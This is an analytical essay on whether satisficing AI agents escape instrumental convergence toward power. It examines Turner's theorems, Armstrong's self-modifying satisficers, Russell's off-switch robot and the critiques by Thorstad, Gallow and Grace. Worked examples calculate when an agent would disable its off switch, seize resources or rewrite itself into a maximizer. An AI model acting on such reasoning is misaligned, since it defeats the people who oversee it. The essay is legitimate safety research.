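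The reply is correct, but it limits the result to agents that can bring about any outcome they select and that select outcomes without regard to how they will reach them. The result doesn't describe an agent that thinks of a few ordinary plans and takes the first one that meets its threshold. Asked for ten paperclips, such an agent looks in the drawer. It never considers the vast range of situations in which there are ten paperclips and the agent also has a great deal of money.

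Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the answer depends on what the agent chooses among. Their main case is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has five actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that he will die unless he climbs down. Their theorem implies that if the agent's decision procedure is retargetable over actions, it will tend to choose one of the other four, because there are more of them. The same theorem implies that if the procedure is retargetable over outcomes, it will tend to climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

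Turner also describes a case in which the number of ways to reach an outcome matters a lot. An agent has a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, half of the others lead to candy, and the rest lead to a hug. A learning algorithm that tries actions at random for a limited time will almost certainly never find the chocolate. Moving the reward to chocolate then doesn't change what it learns, so it isn't retargetable in that direction. With unlimited time it would find the best action for any reward function, and the theorem would apply again. The plan-based share is a better guide to an agent with a limited search, and the outcome-based share is a better guide to one that can try every action.

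Probability theory doesn't determine which count to use. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

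The post is about the goals that future AI systems might have. A commenter objected that the choice of count matters less there than the paradox suggests, because almost any reasonable way of counting possible goals leaves very few that are friendly to humans. The post's author replied, by analogy, that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs. The author accepted that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it resembles how the system actually comes about.

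For satisficers, the commenter's defence works only when the goal is hard. All reasonable ways of counting agree at a threshold of 50 boxes, but at a threshold of 1 the answer can be 5% or 91% depending on the method. Settling it requires finding out how the agent chooses.

### Whether the argument assumes a random choice

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works on AI agents with limited aspirations, made a different objection. He accepted that Turner's argument applies to maximizers, quantilizers and ordinary satisficers. But Turner had also claimed that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the problem, and Heitzig could find no formal proof of that. Turner's reasons looked to him like another counting argument, which seemed to assume that the agent picks uniformly at random from some set, and Heitzig's own designs don't pick that way.

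The 2022 paper contains the missing proof, which doesn't assume a random choice. It requires only that the procedure's choice depend on nothing except expected utilities. For example, a robot might always choose the fruit whose utility is closest to the threshold, which involves no randomness. With a threshold of 2, it takes whichever fruit is worth 2. That is the cherry in two of the six orderings and the banana or the apple in the other four, so the average is again 2/3. Heitzig's objection therefore fails against the theorem as stated.

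His approach escapes for another reason. He wants agents to choose among adequate plans using explicit safety criteria, such as how much power a plan would give the agent. This procedure uses information other than expected utility, so it doesn't ignore labels. Suppose the robot takes the cherry whenever the cherry is good enough, because the cherry requires no extra power. It takes the cherry in all six orderings at a threshold of 1, in four at 2, and in two at 3. Its average chance of choosing from the larger set therefore rises from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3.

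Something similar happens if the robot merely has habits. For example, its base distribution might give the cherry 95% of the weight and the other two fruits 2.5% each. The robot then picks among the fruits that pass in proportion to those weights.

| Fruits that pass | Picks uniformly | Picks by habit, with 95% on the cherry | Takes the cherry if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67% | 5% | 0% |
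| Two | 67% | 35% | 33% |
| One | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Difficulty matters again in the last two columns. When only one fruit passes, all three rules select it. When several pass, a rule can favour the cherry only if it distinguishes the cherry from the other fruits. The satisficer behind s(t) can do this because it picks good-enough plans in proportion to an uneven base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers likewise requires a uniform base distribution. Turner has conjectured that it extends to other base distributions that give the larger set enough probability, but a distribution concentrated on modest behaviour wouldn't meet that condition.

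This matters more in practice than in the example of the three fruits, because easy goals produce many ties. If the office's agent gets a utility of 1 for ten or more paperclips and 0 for fewer, every outcome with at least ten paperclips is equally good. Going to the drawer and buying a factory then have the same expected utility if both are sure to work, so the agent's choice between them will depend on something else, such as habit, laziness or a safety rule.

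### Turner's exceptions and later doubts

When Turner published the satisficer result, he listed several ways to avoid the tendency towards power. One is to use a procedure biased towards options that don't require power. His main example is imitation learning, in which an AI learns to copy people. A utility function can't redirect an imitator, and people seldom seize power in the behaviour it copies. But imitation is less flexible, because it may be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if nobody can demonstrate one.

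Another exception applies when designers know a lot about the goals they will specify. Turner imagines an agent that sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and a utility function that gives zero if the pixel ever appears. Designers who know this can rule out most of the power-seeking members of the function's orbit. Turner considers relying on such knowledge risky, because people often fail to foresee what an objective will lead to.

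This exception seems more important for modest goals than Turner allows. The theorem covers all the ways of rearranging a utility function, and few of these resemble anything people in an office would request. For example, one rearrangement of "ten paperclips on the desk" might value only situations in which the desk is on the roof and the agent owns a shipping company. The office workers know they didn't ask for that, but they don't know how the agent will choose among the many outcomes that do satisfy the request. The theorem helps with that question only if the agent ignores everything except utility. Turner noted that his theorems don't account for how people would express goals in practice. Thorstad goes further, arguing that they don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the case for AI risk needs.

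The theorem doesn't apply to weak agents either. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No choice of rewards for the items in the game would make it learn to leave, so it isn't retargetable away from the room. The later algorithm Go-Explore finds much more of the level and is probably far more retargetable, and Turner expects competence to have a similar effect in Minecraft. But the theorem still applies to an agent that doesn't know every option if the power-seeking things it knows how to do contain copies of the other things it knows how to do.

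Turner has since become much more critical of how people use these results. He thinks the 2021 paper made a serious mistake in treating the reward function as the trained agent's goal. Reward adjusts an AI during training, and the trained AI may not aim at reward at all. The 2022 paper, in his view, makes the mistake less strongly, and it includes a footnote about it. He has also conceded to an early critic that studying optimal policies was misguided in the first place. He still finds the theorems interesting as claims about agents that plan using an internal utility function.

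In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and cited his two papers on power as evidence. The essay attacks the claim that training will probably produce a scheming AI, one that hides its true goals, because most possible AI systems scheme. It quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so by a simple count, the network should fail on new problems. It succeeded because training doesn't pick uniformly among the functions that fit the data.

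That is a strong objection to equal weighting, and it applies to a satisficer whenever training has shaped what the agent is likely to do. It doesn't affect the proof, which concerns agents that choose by expected utility alone. Turner limited his criticism to AI systems that developers don't deliberately train to pursue goals. He still worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large-scale projects. When a commenter asked about long training in rich environments that rewards an AI for the outcomes it achieves, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce an agent with broad aims, although it wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

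## The view that a modest goal gives no protection

Turner's theorems compare many goals. Other critics of satisficing take a single modest goal, such as making ten paperclips, and argue that an agent with only that goal still has reason to gather resources, because it can always doubt whether it has succeeded, it may find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer than to do the job as a satisficer, and people may stop it before it finishes.

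### Doubt about whether the job is done

Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice is a well-known illustration of the argument from doubt. Mickey Mouse commands a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. When he tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and builds helpers that continue pouring. In Arbital's more careful version of the order, Mickey wants the cauldron full before one o'clock, and the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The job is now limited to one cauldron and a set time, and a few buckets of water seem enough for the highest possible score.

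If the broomstick maximizes expected utility, it floods the workshop anyway. The cauldron may look full only because the broomstick's camera is faulty, or because a memory error has given it a false record of the buckets it poured. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, an agent should not assign a probability of exactly 1 to anything that evidence could show to be false. So the broomstick might be 99.99% sure that the cauldron is full, and another bucket would make it slightly surer. More effort always raises its expected utility a little, up to the most effort it can exert. The broomstick has no reason to pour after the one o'clock deadline, but the deadline does not limit how much it does before then.

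The car-painting AI has the same problem. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility. Arbital states more generally that if every plan has a better alternative that uses one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of instrumental convergence, makes the same argument about counting in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers an AI that runs a paperclip factory. Its programmers worry that it will never stop, so they tell it to make one million paperclips instead of as many as possible. The AI can never be certain that it has made a million, so it expects to do slightly better by counting them again than by halting. It may also make extra paperclips, or build a huge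 computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

An earlier version of the case is conditional. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost" to doing so. If each check has even a small cost, the agent soon stops checking whether it has succeeded. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of having failed, and each check lets it find and correct nine-tenths of the remaining failures. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.09, the second by 0.009, the third by 0.0009 and the fourth by 0.00009. If each check costs as much as a 0.0001 chance of success, the agent makes three checks and stops. If better technology cut that cost by a factor of a hundred million, it would make eleven.

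Drastic ways of checking also carry risks. After eleven checks, the chance of a mistake is one in a trillion. Seizing a country's computers to check again would probably create a greater risk that somebody destroys the paperclips. So the capped maximizer goes on forever only if further action is always easy enough and safe enough to be worth it. That condition is hard to meet, although Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become much easier as technology improves.

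A satisficer can stop without any such cost. With a threshold of 0.95, the broomstick can fill the cauldron and do no more, but nothing forbids it from flooding the workshop or even destroying the world after one o'clock.

Bostrom gives a similar answer to the proposal of a 95% threshold. He argues that the AI might not choose a way of reaching 95% that people would find natural, according to John Danaher's commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Danaher was unsure how seriously to take such far-fetched possibilities. The answer is also weaker than the original argument that a capped maximizer has a reason to keep going, because it shows only that a satisficer has no reason to stop.

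The forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* argues that an agent with a 95% threshold doesn't need to be certain that it is 95% certain. If the program halts when its estimate passes 0.95, it will halt at that point whether or not it has a view about the estimate. One commenter warned designers not to write the certainty into the utility function instead, because an agent that wants to be confident could become confident by manipulating its own beliefs.

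### Demanded certainty as a form of difficulty

People who set a goal can also demand far more than 95%. Consider again the agent that makes up to 10 boxes of paperclips with its own means, and up to 100 if it acquires resources. Suppose a customer wants one sound batch of three boxes, and each batch the agent makes has an independent 90% chance of being sound. If it makes n batches,

P(at least one sound batch) = 1 − 0.1<sup>n</sup>

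Two batches give 99%, and each further batch divides the remaining doubt by ten. The table uses the same base distribution as before, so a plan is good enough if it produces enough boxes for the required number of batches.

| Certainty demanded | Batches needed | Boxes needed | Difficulty in bits | Acquiring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 95% | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 9 | 2.8 | 32% |
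| 99.99% | 4 | 12 | 4.5 | 100% |
| All but one in a billion | 9 | 27 | 4.8 | 100% |

The customer never wants more than three boxes, but a demand for 99.99% certainty requires making 12. The agent can't make that many with its own means, so every good-enough plan involves acquiring resources. A maximizer would make 33 batches, the most it can, for any of these customers, because each extra batch adds a little certainty.

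A goal that looks modest can therefore be hard if the agent has to be certain of achieving it. But when attempts are independent, more certainty takes fairly little extra work. Going from 95% certainty to a one-in-a-billion doubt takes only seven more batches, and an agent that could make 30 boxes with its own means would not need to acquire anything.

Repetition is much less useful when the attempts share a weakness. Suppose that a single camera guides the machine that makes all the batches. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the camera is broken, in which case every batch is bad. The chance of success becomes

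0.999 × (1 − 0.1<sup>n</sup>)

Two batches now give 98.9%, and nine give slightly less than 99.9%. No number of batches gives 99.99%. Counting has the same limitation, because a broken camera can produce the same wrong total a thousand times.

To become surer, the agent has to do something different, such as get a second camera or ask a person to look. This may mean acquiring resources, but it may also mean going back to the user. A commenter on the termination puzzle expected that, after a few photographs of its paperclips, a machine would mainly be unsure whether they were what the user meant, so any decent system would ask. Another replied that a system seeking maximal confidence would ask and then do other things too, since something could always raise its confidence a little. That is true of a maximizer, but a satisficer with a threshold of 95% can ignore the camera, because two batches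 are still enough.

### Becoming a maximizer

A stopping rule is useful only while it remains part of the agent. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to modify itself might not keep its rule. His agent values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong points out that, for any utility function U,

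E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

where E is the expected value. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes settles for a worse one. So if a satisficer has a strategy for reaching its target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting that maximizer take over. When the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this trick. He allowed an exception for cases in which other agents punish an agent for being a maximizer.

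Instead of modifying itself, a satisficer could build a separate maximizer, which, as one commenter noted, might go on gathering resources after the satisficer had what it wanted. Arbital compares this with a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. In a less dramatic variant, at many points in an agent's thinking it would be just as easy to take the best solution as a random good one. Arbital therefore calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would accept building another satisficer but may equally accept building a maximizer.

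Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is good enough if remaining a satisficer is, but not that remaining a satisficer falls short. A commenter asked whether an agent that expected to do well enough as a satisficer wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. The reply was that staying as it is might not meet the target, because an agent content with that would never get anything done. But an agent can stay as it is and still make its paperclips, so the reply doesn't seem to answer the question.

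### The game show

Another commenter came up with a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected winnings are therefore

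½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximizer would hold out for the larger prize and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches the target, so Sally turns herself into one before the toss. Armstrong liked the example and added a reference to it in his post.

Sally has to change because her target is higher than what she can expect as she is. With a target of 8.5 or less, she could go on stage unchanged. She could still rewrite herself, since 9 would also meet the target, but she wouldn't need to. With a target above 9, even becoming a maximizer wouldn't be enough.

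So difficulty matters for self-modification much as it does for resources. Suppose 1% of an agent's ordinary plans hand the job to a maximizer, and those plans are always good enough. If 90% of its other plans are also good enough, only about 1% of the good-enough plans use a maximizer. If just one in a thousand of the others is good enough, the share rises to about 91%. This assumes that the agent picks each good-enough plan in proportion to how often it would ordinarily pick it. An agent that tries the simplest plan first might rewrite itself even for an easy goal, if the rewrite takes one command and doing the job directly takes a week.

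Sally could also reach her target with a less thorough change, by deciding before the toss to turn down the first prize and then sticking to that decision. Some commenters observed that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole strategy in advance and keeps to it, already does this. Armstrong inferred that such satisficers would still behave as maximizers in many situations. A commenter replied that they remain closer to ordinary satisficers, because they can still use their original rule to choose among strategies that reach the target. The commenter seems right about easy goals, for which there are many such strategies.

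One objection to the example is that it relies on two different definitions of a satisficer. An agent that is content with an expected utility of 9 would see before the toss that a strategy worth 9 was available, and would accept it. An agent that maximizes a utility function capped at 9 would value 9 paperclips and 10 equally. Neither agent has any reason to modify itself, so the example works only if Sally has a threshold before the toss and a capped utility function after it.

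The objection holds for the capped function, which gives an expected utility of 8.5 whatever Sally does. But she can instead apply a threshold to expected utility throughout. Once she has won the toss, a guaranteed 9 meets that threshold, so she takes it. The example depends on her reconsidering at each step and accepting the first offer that is good enough.

Armstrong later came to think that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. In a 2015 post, he described an agent that can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could simply press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything and still press it, or first send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet the threshold, so designers who want restraint have to add it. This claim is weaker than the title of his 2011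 post, but I think it is much harder to dispute.

Adding restraint is not straightforward. Suppose designers require that once the agent's expected utility reaches the threshold, it never falls below that level again. The agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because no new information could then lower its estimate, a problem raised in the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post.

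Designers could instead set an upper bound as well as a lower one. A commenter suggested an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. Such an agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function and that the disagreement had become linguistic. A practical flaw is that the agent would also be satisfied with a one-in-ten chance of 100 paperclips and otherwise none, because the expected number is 10. A better rule would require a 95% chance that the actual number is between 8 and 11. This rule excludes the gamble and still lets the agent stop, but it doesn't limit what else the agent does along the way.

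### People who might stop the agent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the well-known example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers have since tested language models for this behavior. Bostrom argues more generally that if an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can often make success more likely if it is still around to act. He notes that humans might threaten such an agent, and that even a goal like making paperclips could give it a reason to eliminate threats.

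Suppose the robot gets the coffee 99% of the time if nobody stops it, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will. Its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If it could disable its off switch at no risk, the chance would rise to 99%, so a maximizer would disable it. A satisficer with a threshold of 95% can leave the switch alone as long as the chance of interference is no more than about 4%. If that chance were 10%, the robot would succeed only 89% of the time, and it would have to find some way of making interference less likely.

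How likely people are to interfere depends largely on what the agent wants. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because people would oppose it and might defeat it. It might instead make very modest demands, which people would be more likely to grant. An office will probably give an agent ten paperclips if it asks for them, but someone will probably shut down an agent that sets out to make a few trillion. Opposition is therefore part of what makes an ambitious goal hard.

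Tampering with the switch also involves some risk. If tampering works 95% of the time and otherwise leads people to switch the robot off, the robot's chance of getting the coffee falls from 98% to 94%. Even a maximizer would then leave the switch alone, and a satisficer with a threshold of 95% would have to reject tampering. This reply is weaker if the robot can disable the switch without anyone noticing.

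A modest goal may also meet resistance for reasons unrelated to its size. Somebody may want to switch the robot off because it needs repairs or because a child is in its way. The 1% chance of interference is an average over all the robot's trips, and when a person reaches for the switch, the chance is close to 100%. If the robot makes a new plan at that moment, almost no plan that leaves the switch alone will get the coffee, so an easy goal has become hard. The robot's original plan, to fetch the coffee unless somebody switched it off, had a 98% chance of success when the robot adopted it. If the robot keeps to that plan, as Sally could have kept to her decision to refuse the first prize, it lets the person switch it off.

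## The view that even a hard goal does not make power-seeking the default

Sceptics about instrumental convergence can accept that an agent needs more than a small office budget to make ten billion paperclips, but they deny that the agent will therefore try to gain power over people. They think the usual arguments give too little support for the conclusion that agents will seek power because it is useful, and for the further conclusion that they will seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe.

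### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: for a wide range of goals and situations, certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

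Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence infers Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as resources) from Goal Realization (those things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals). Thorstad denies that this follows, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

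The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is larger still. Thorstad observes that most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would do serious harm for it, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. He adds that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

The bank example works because Thorstad has many values, whereas the office's agent might care only about paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes convergence scenarios for assuming a single overriding goal, since agents with several goals have to compromise. But an extra goal restrains an agent only if it conflicts with gaining power. For example, wanting staples as well as paperclips would give an agent a second reason to want a factory.

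### How bad the agent's values would have to be

An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment serious enough that they could lead an AI to disempower people. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs that harm.

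Both can occur in the agent that makes up to 10 boxes of paperclips with its own means and up to 100 if it acquires resources. Suppose that acquiring them means seizing them from people, and that the agent subtracts a penalty c from the utility of any plan that does so. A plan that seizes resources and makes n boxes is good enough if

n − c ≥ t

With a threshold of 9 and a penalty of 1, a seizing plan passes if it makes at least 10 boxes, and 90% of them do. This agent underweights the harm. Even with a penalty of 50, 41% of the seizing plans pass, because they make enough boxes to offset it. Only a penalty above 91 excludes them all.

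A maximizer would stop seizing resources at a slightly lower penalty. Its best honest plan makes 10 boxes, so it seizes nothing once the penalty exceeds 90. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 might occasionally seize resources even with a penalty of 98, because it accepts plans it rates much lower than the alternatives. Capping the utility function solves this problem. If the agent has an order for 9 boxes and gives no credit for more, a seizing plan scores at most 9 − c, so even a tiny penalty c puts the plan below a threshold of 9.

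Thorstad doubts that training will produce values as bad as the argument requires. He accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. For example, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. In an example of Stuart Russell's, an AI gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused on moral grounds.

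The refusal is evidence that the model recognizes the harm, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do during a long task with real tools. In his 2024 paper on the theorems, Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He argues that anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to lack moral motivation has to give a reason.

### Which objections to the theorems apply to satisficers

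Thorstad makes three objections to the 2021 theorem, which is about optimal agents keeping their options open. Turner and his colleagues suggested that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they offered this only as a conjecture. Thorstad replies that an agent might keep its options open to benefit humanity or save the whales. A satisficer might do so for the same reasons. Having more options also need not mean having power over others, since a robot gains no such power by having two fruits to choose from instead of one.

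Thorstad also objects to counting states to predict what an agent will do. In the original model, an agent that shuts down stays in a single state forever. He replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, counting them is a poor guide to its behaviour.

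This objection is especially damaging to Turner's result about satisficers, which depends on counting outcomes. The paperclip agent has 10 outcomes without extra resources and 100 with them, so on average over all rearrangements of its utilities, it acquires resources 91% of the time. If it also has a notepad that it can use only when it acquires nothing, and can write any number from 1 to 100 on it, it has 1,000 outcomes without extra resources and the average falls to 9%, although nothing important has changed. The notepad makes no difference when the order is for 50 boxes, because the agent still can't reach that threshold without extra resources. The Dreamland objection therefore undermines the claim that satisficers tend towards power at every threshold, but not the claim that a particular hard goal requires resources.

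Thorstad's remaining objection, which applies to satisficers too, is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but he did not come close to becoming that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of acts creates many more bad rearrangements without making him any more likely to have bad values.

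### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires, and asks what it would be rational for her to do.

Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't think trying to become one is worth the time, and he would probably fail anyway. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

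In Gallow's model, each possible world has a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, and each is drawn from a distribution symmetric around the same average. A possible world includes what Sia did, so she can care about how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If her only choices are to acquire resources or not, we should give even odds that she acquires them. With n acts available, the chance that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

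He does find three weaker tendencies. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. If her desires for the possible worlds have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

standard deviation of EU(act) = σ × √(Σ P(world | act)<sup>2</sup>)

The expected utility of an act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ. With four equally likely results, the standard deviation is half that, because good and bad results partly cancel out. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be the best of several. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

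Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first. Keeping them gives her the better of two random values. Changing them gives her a third value from the same distribution, which is lower two-thirds of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

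Finally, Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later. If someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and she can take only one, there is a 90% chance that she will pass up the first. This resembles Turner's result, but Gallow points out that having more choices is different from staying safe. Suppose that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so she will probably play.

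None of this makes it likely that she would eliminate humanity. People might respond unpredictably, so trying to eliminate them could leave more to chance. A world without them might also give her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions. Even if she were more likely to eliminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might still be very unlikely to do it.

Gallow's Sia is a maximizer. If she were a satisficer, her attitude to chance would depend on the threshold. The table shows how likely two acts are to be good enough when her desires have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

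| Threshold | Act with one certain result | Act with four equally likely results |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% |

Raising the threshold from low to high shifts the advantage from the unpredictable act to the predictable one. Difficulty therefore matters even when desires are random, but it encourages predictability, and Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally makes the future more predictable.

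His model describes an agent whose goal we know nothing about. But the office knows that it asked for ten billion paperclips, so it has reason to expect that more resources would help.

### The cost of taking over the world

Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that few goals make it worth trying to take over the world, given the effort and resources required. She would like some romance, and controlling the universe would help if it took no effort, but trying to gain that control would be a ridiculously difficult way to find romance. She accepts that taking over might be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be easy enough to be the best move for almost any goal. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People might buy too much from Amazon, but the systems would never find that murdering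 everyone was their best strategy.

Suppose an agent's ordinary plan works with probability p, and an attempt to take control of the world works with probability r. If the takeover succeeds, the agent is certain to achieve its goal, and if it fails, the agent loses any chance of achieving it. A maximizer will attempt the takeover only if r > p. If the ordinary plan has a 90% chance of working, the takeover needs a higher chance than that. But if the ordinary plan has a one-in-a-million chance, a takeover with a one-in-a-thousand chance is better. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for easy goals.

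A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 would reject both of those long shots, but the definition leaves open what it does if no plan meets the threshold. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also leaves open how likely agents are to seek power when they will probably fail and failing would leave them worse off.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that people will give AI systems harder and harder objectives, some of which will eventually be harder than disempowering humanity. An AI can drive a car across town by familiar methods, but one that reliably does something all of humanity currently can't do must have found a new method, and they expect most new methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They admit that they rely on "fuzzy intuitions" for part of their case, the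 claim that any objective that would make the world permanently safe from dangerous AI is hard enough to be catastrophic by default.

A commenter objected that the world will become harder to take over as people gain experience and use some AI systems to control others. Weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful, but no single soldier can take over even a small city. One of the two authors agreed that their post hadn't dealt with this objection well, but still expected AI to improve faster than people's ability to control it. The author also worried that AI systems could end up running the economy without any of them visibly seizing power.

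### Needing some resources and needing control

Sceptics can accept that every plan for a hard goal acquires resources, because resource acquisition covers everything from a second budget to the entire world. If the paperclip agent has an order for 12 boxes and can make only 10 with the resources it has, all its good-enough plans acquire more, but it may need only one more roll of wire.

How much the agent acquires will depend on which plans it tends to choose. In the original example, plans that acquire resources are as likely to produce 90 boxes as 12. But people borrow printers much more often than they buy factories, so suppose instead that the probability of such a plan halves with every five extra boxes. We can treat a plan's output as a rough sign of how much it acquires, and call the acquisition large if the plan makes at least 50 boxes. The last two columns give the share of good-enough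 plans that involve a large acquisition.

| Threshold | Good-enough plans that acquire anything | Large, if all outputs are equally likely | Large, if probability halves every five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 57% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 100% | 71% | 6% |
| 45 | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the second set of habits, an agent slightly short of what it needs nearly always acquires only a little more. If the order is for 50 boxes, the agent acquires a lot with either set of habits.

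The agent may also be able to get what it needs by asking, which gives people the chance to say no. If the office supplies the extra wire with the order, the agent doesn't have to acquire anything.

An AI could also trade for what it needs. Grace argues that people get most of their power from what their society knows and makes, and that they buy access to it by selling their work. She expects AI systems that are only somewhat superhuman to do the same instead of building up a private stock of knowledge. Their owners might keep the proceeds, in which case the systems themselves would gain little. Trade could still make an AI very powerful if it kept its earnings and traded for long enough, but a satisficer can stop once it has enough for its order.

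An agent needs to control people when its goal requires something they refuse to give it, or when they would otherwise stop it. Even a very ambitious goal may not meet either condition, though a modest one can.

### Rivals, deadlines and unwilling owners

An agent with a rival may find that no fixed amount of resources is enough. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI that wins elections by placing advertisements very effectively. Once the other party has a similar system, winning becomes harder. Suppose each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. To have a 90% chance, a party must spend nine times as much as its opponent. Two opposing parties can't both have a 90% chance, so if each uses a satisficer with that threshold, at least one will never have a good-enough plan, however much money it raises. It could also improve its chances by weakening its opponent,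 which gives it an incentive to gain power over that opponent but falls well short of a reason to disempower humanity.

Deadlines can make agents more or less likely to seek power. Grace points out that someone playing a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to play better. But a deadline can also leave no time to ask for permission. If finance takes three days to approve a budget and the paperclips are due tomorrow, the agent may have to take the money without approval or miss the deadline. Jenner and Treutlein don't find a deadline of a few years reassuring, because they think an AI capable of taking over the world could do it in less than a year.

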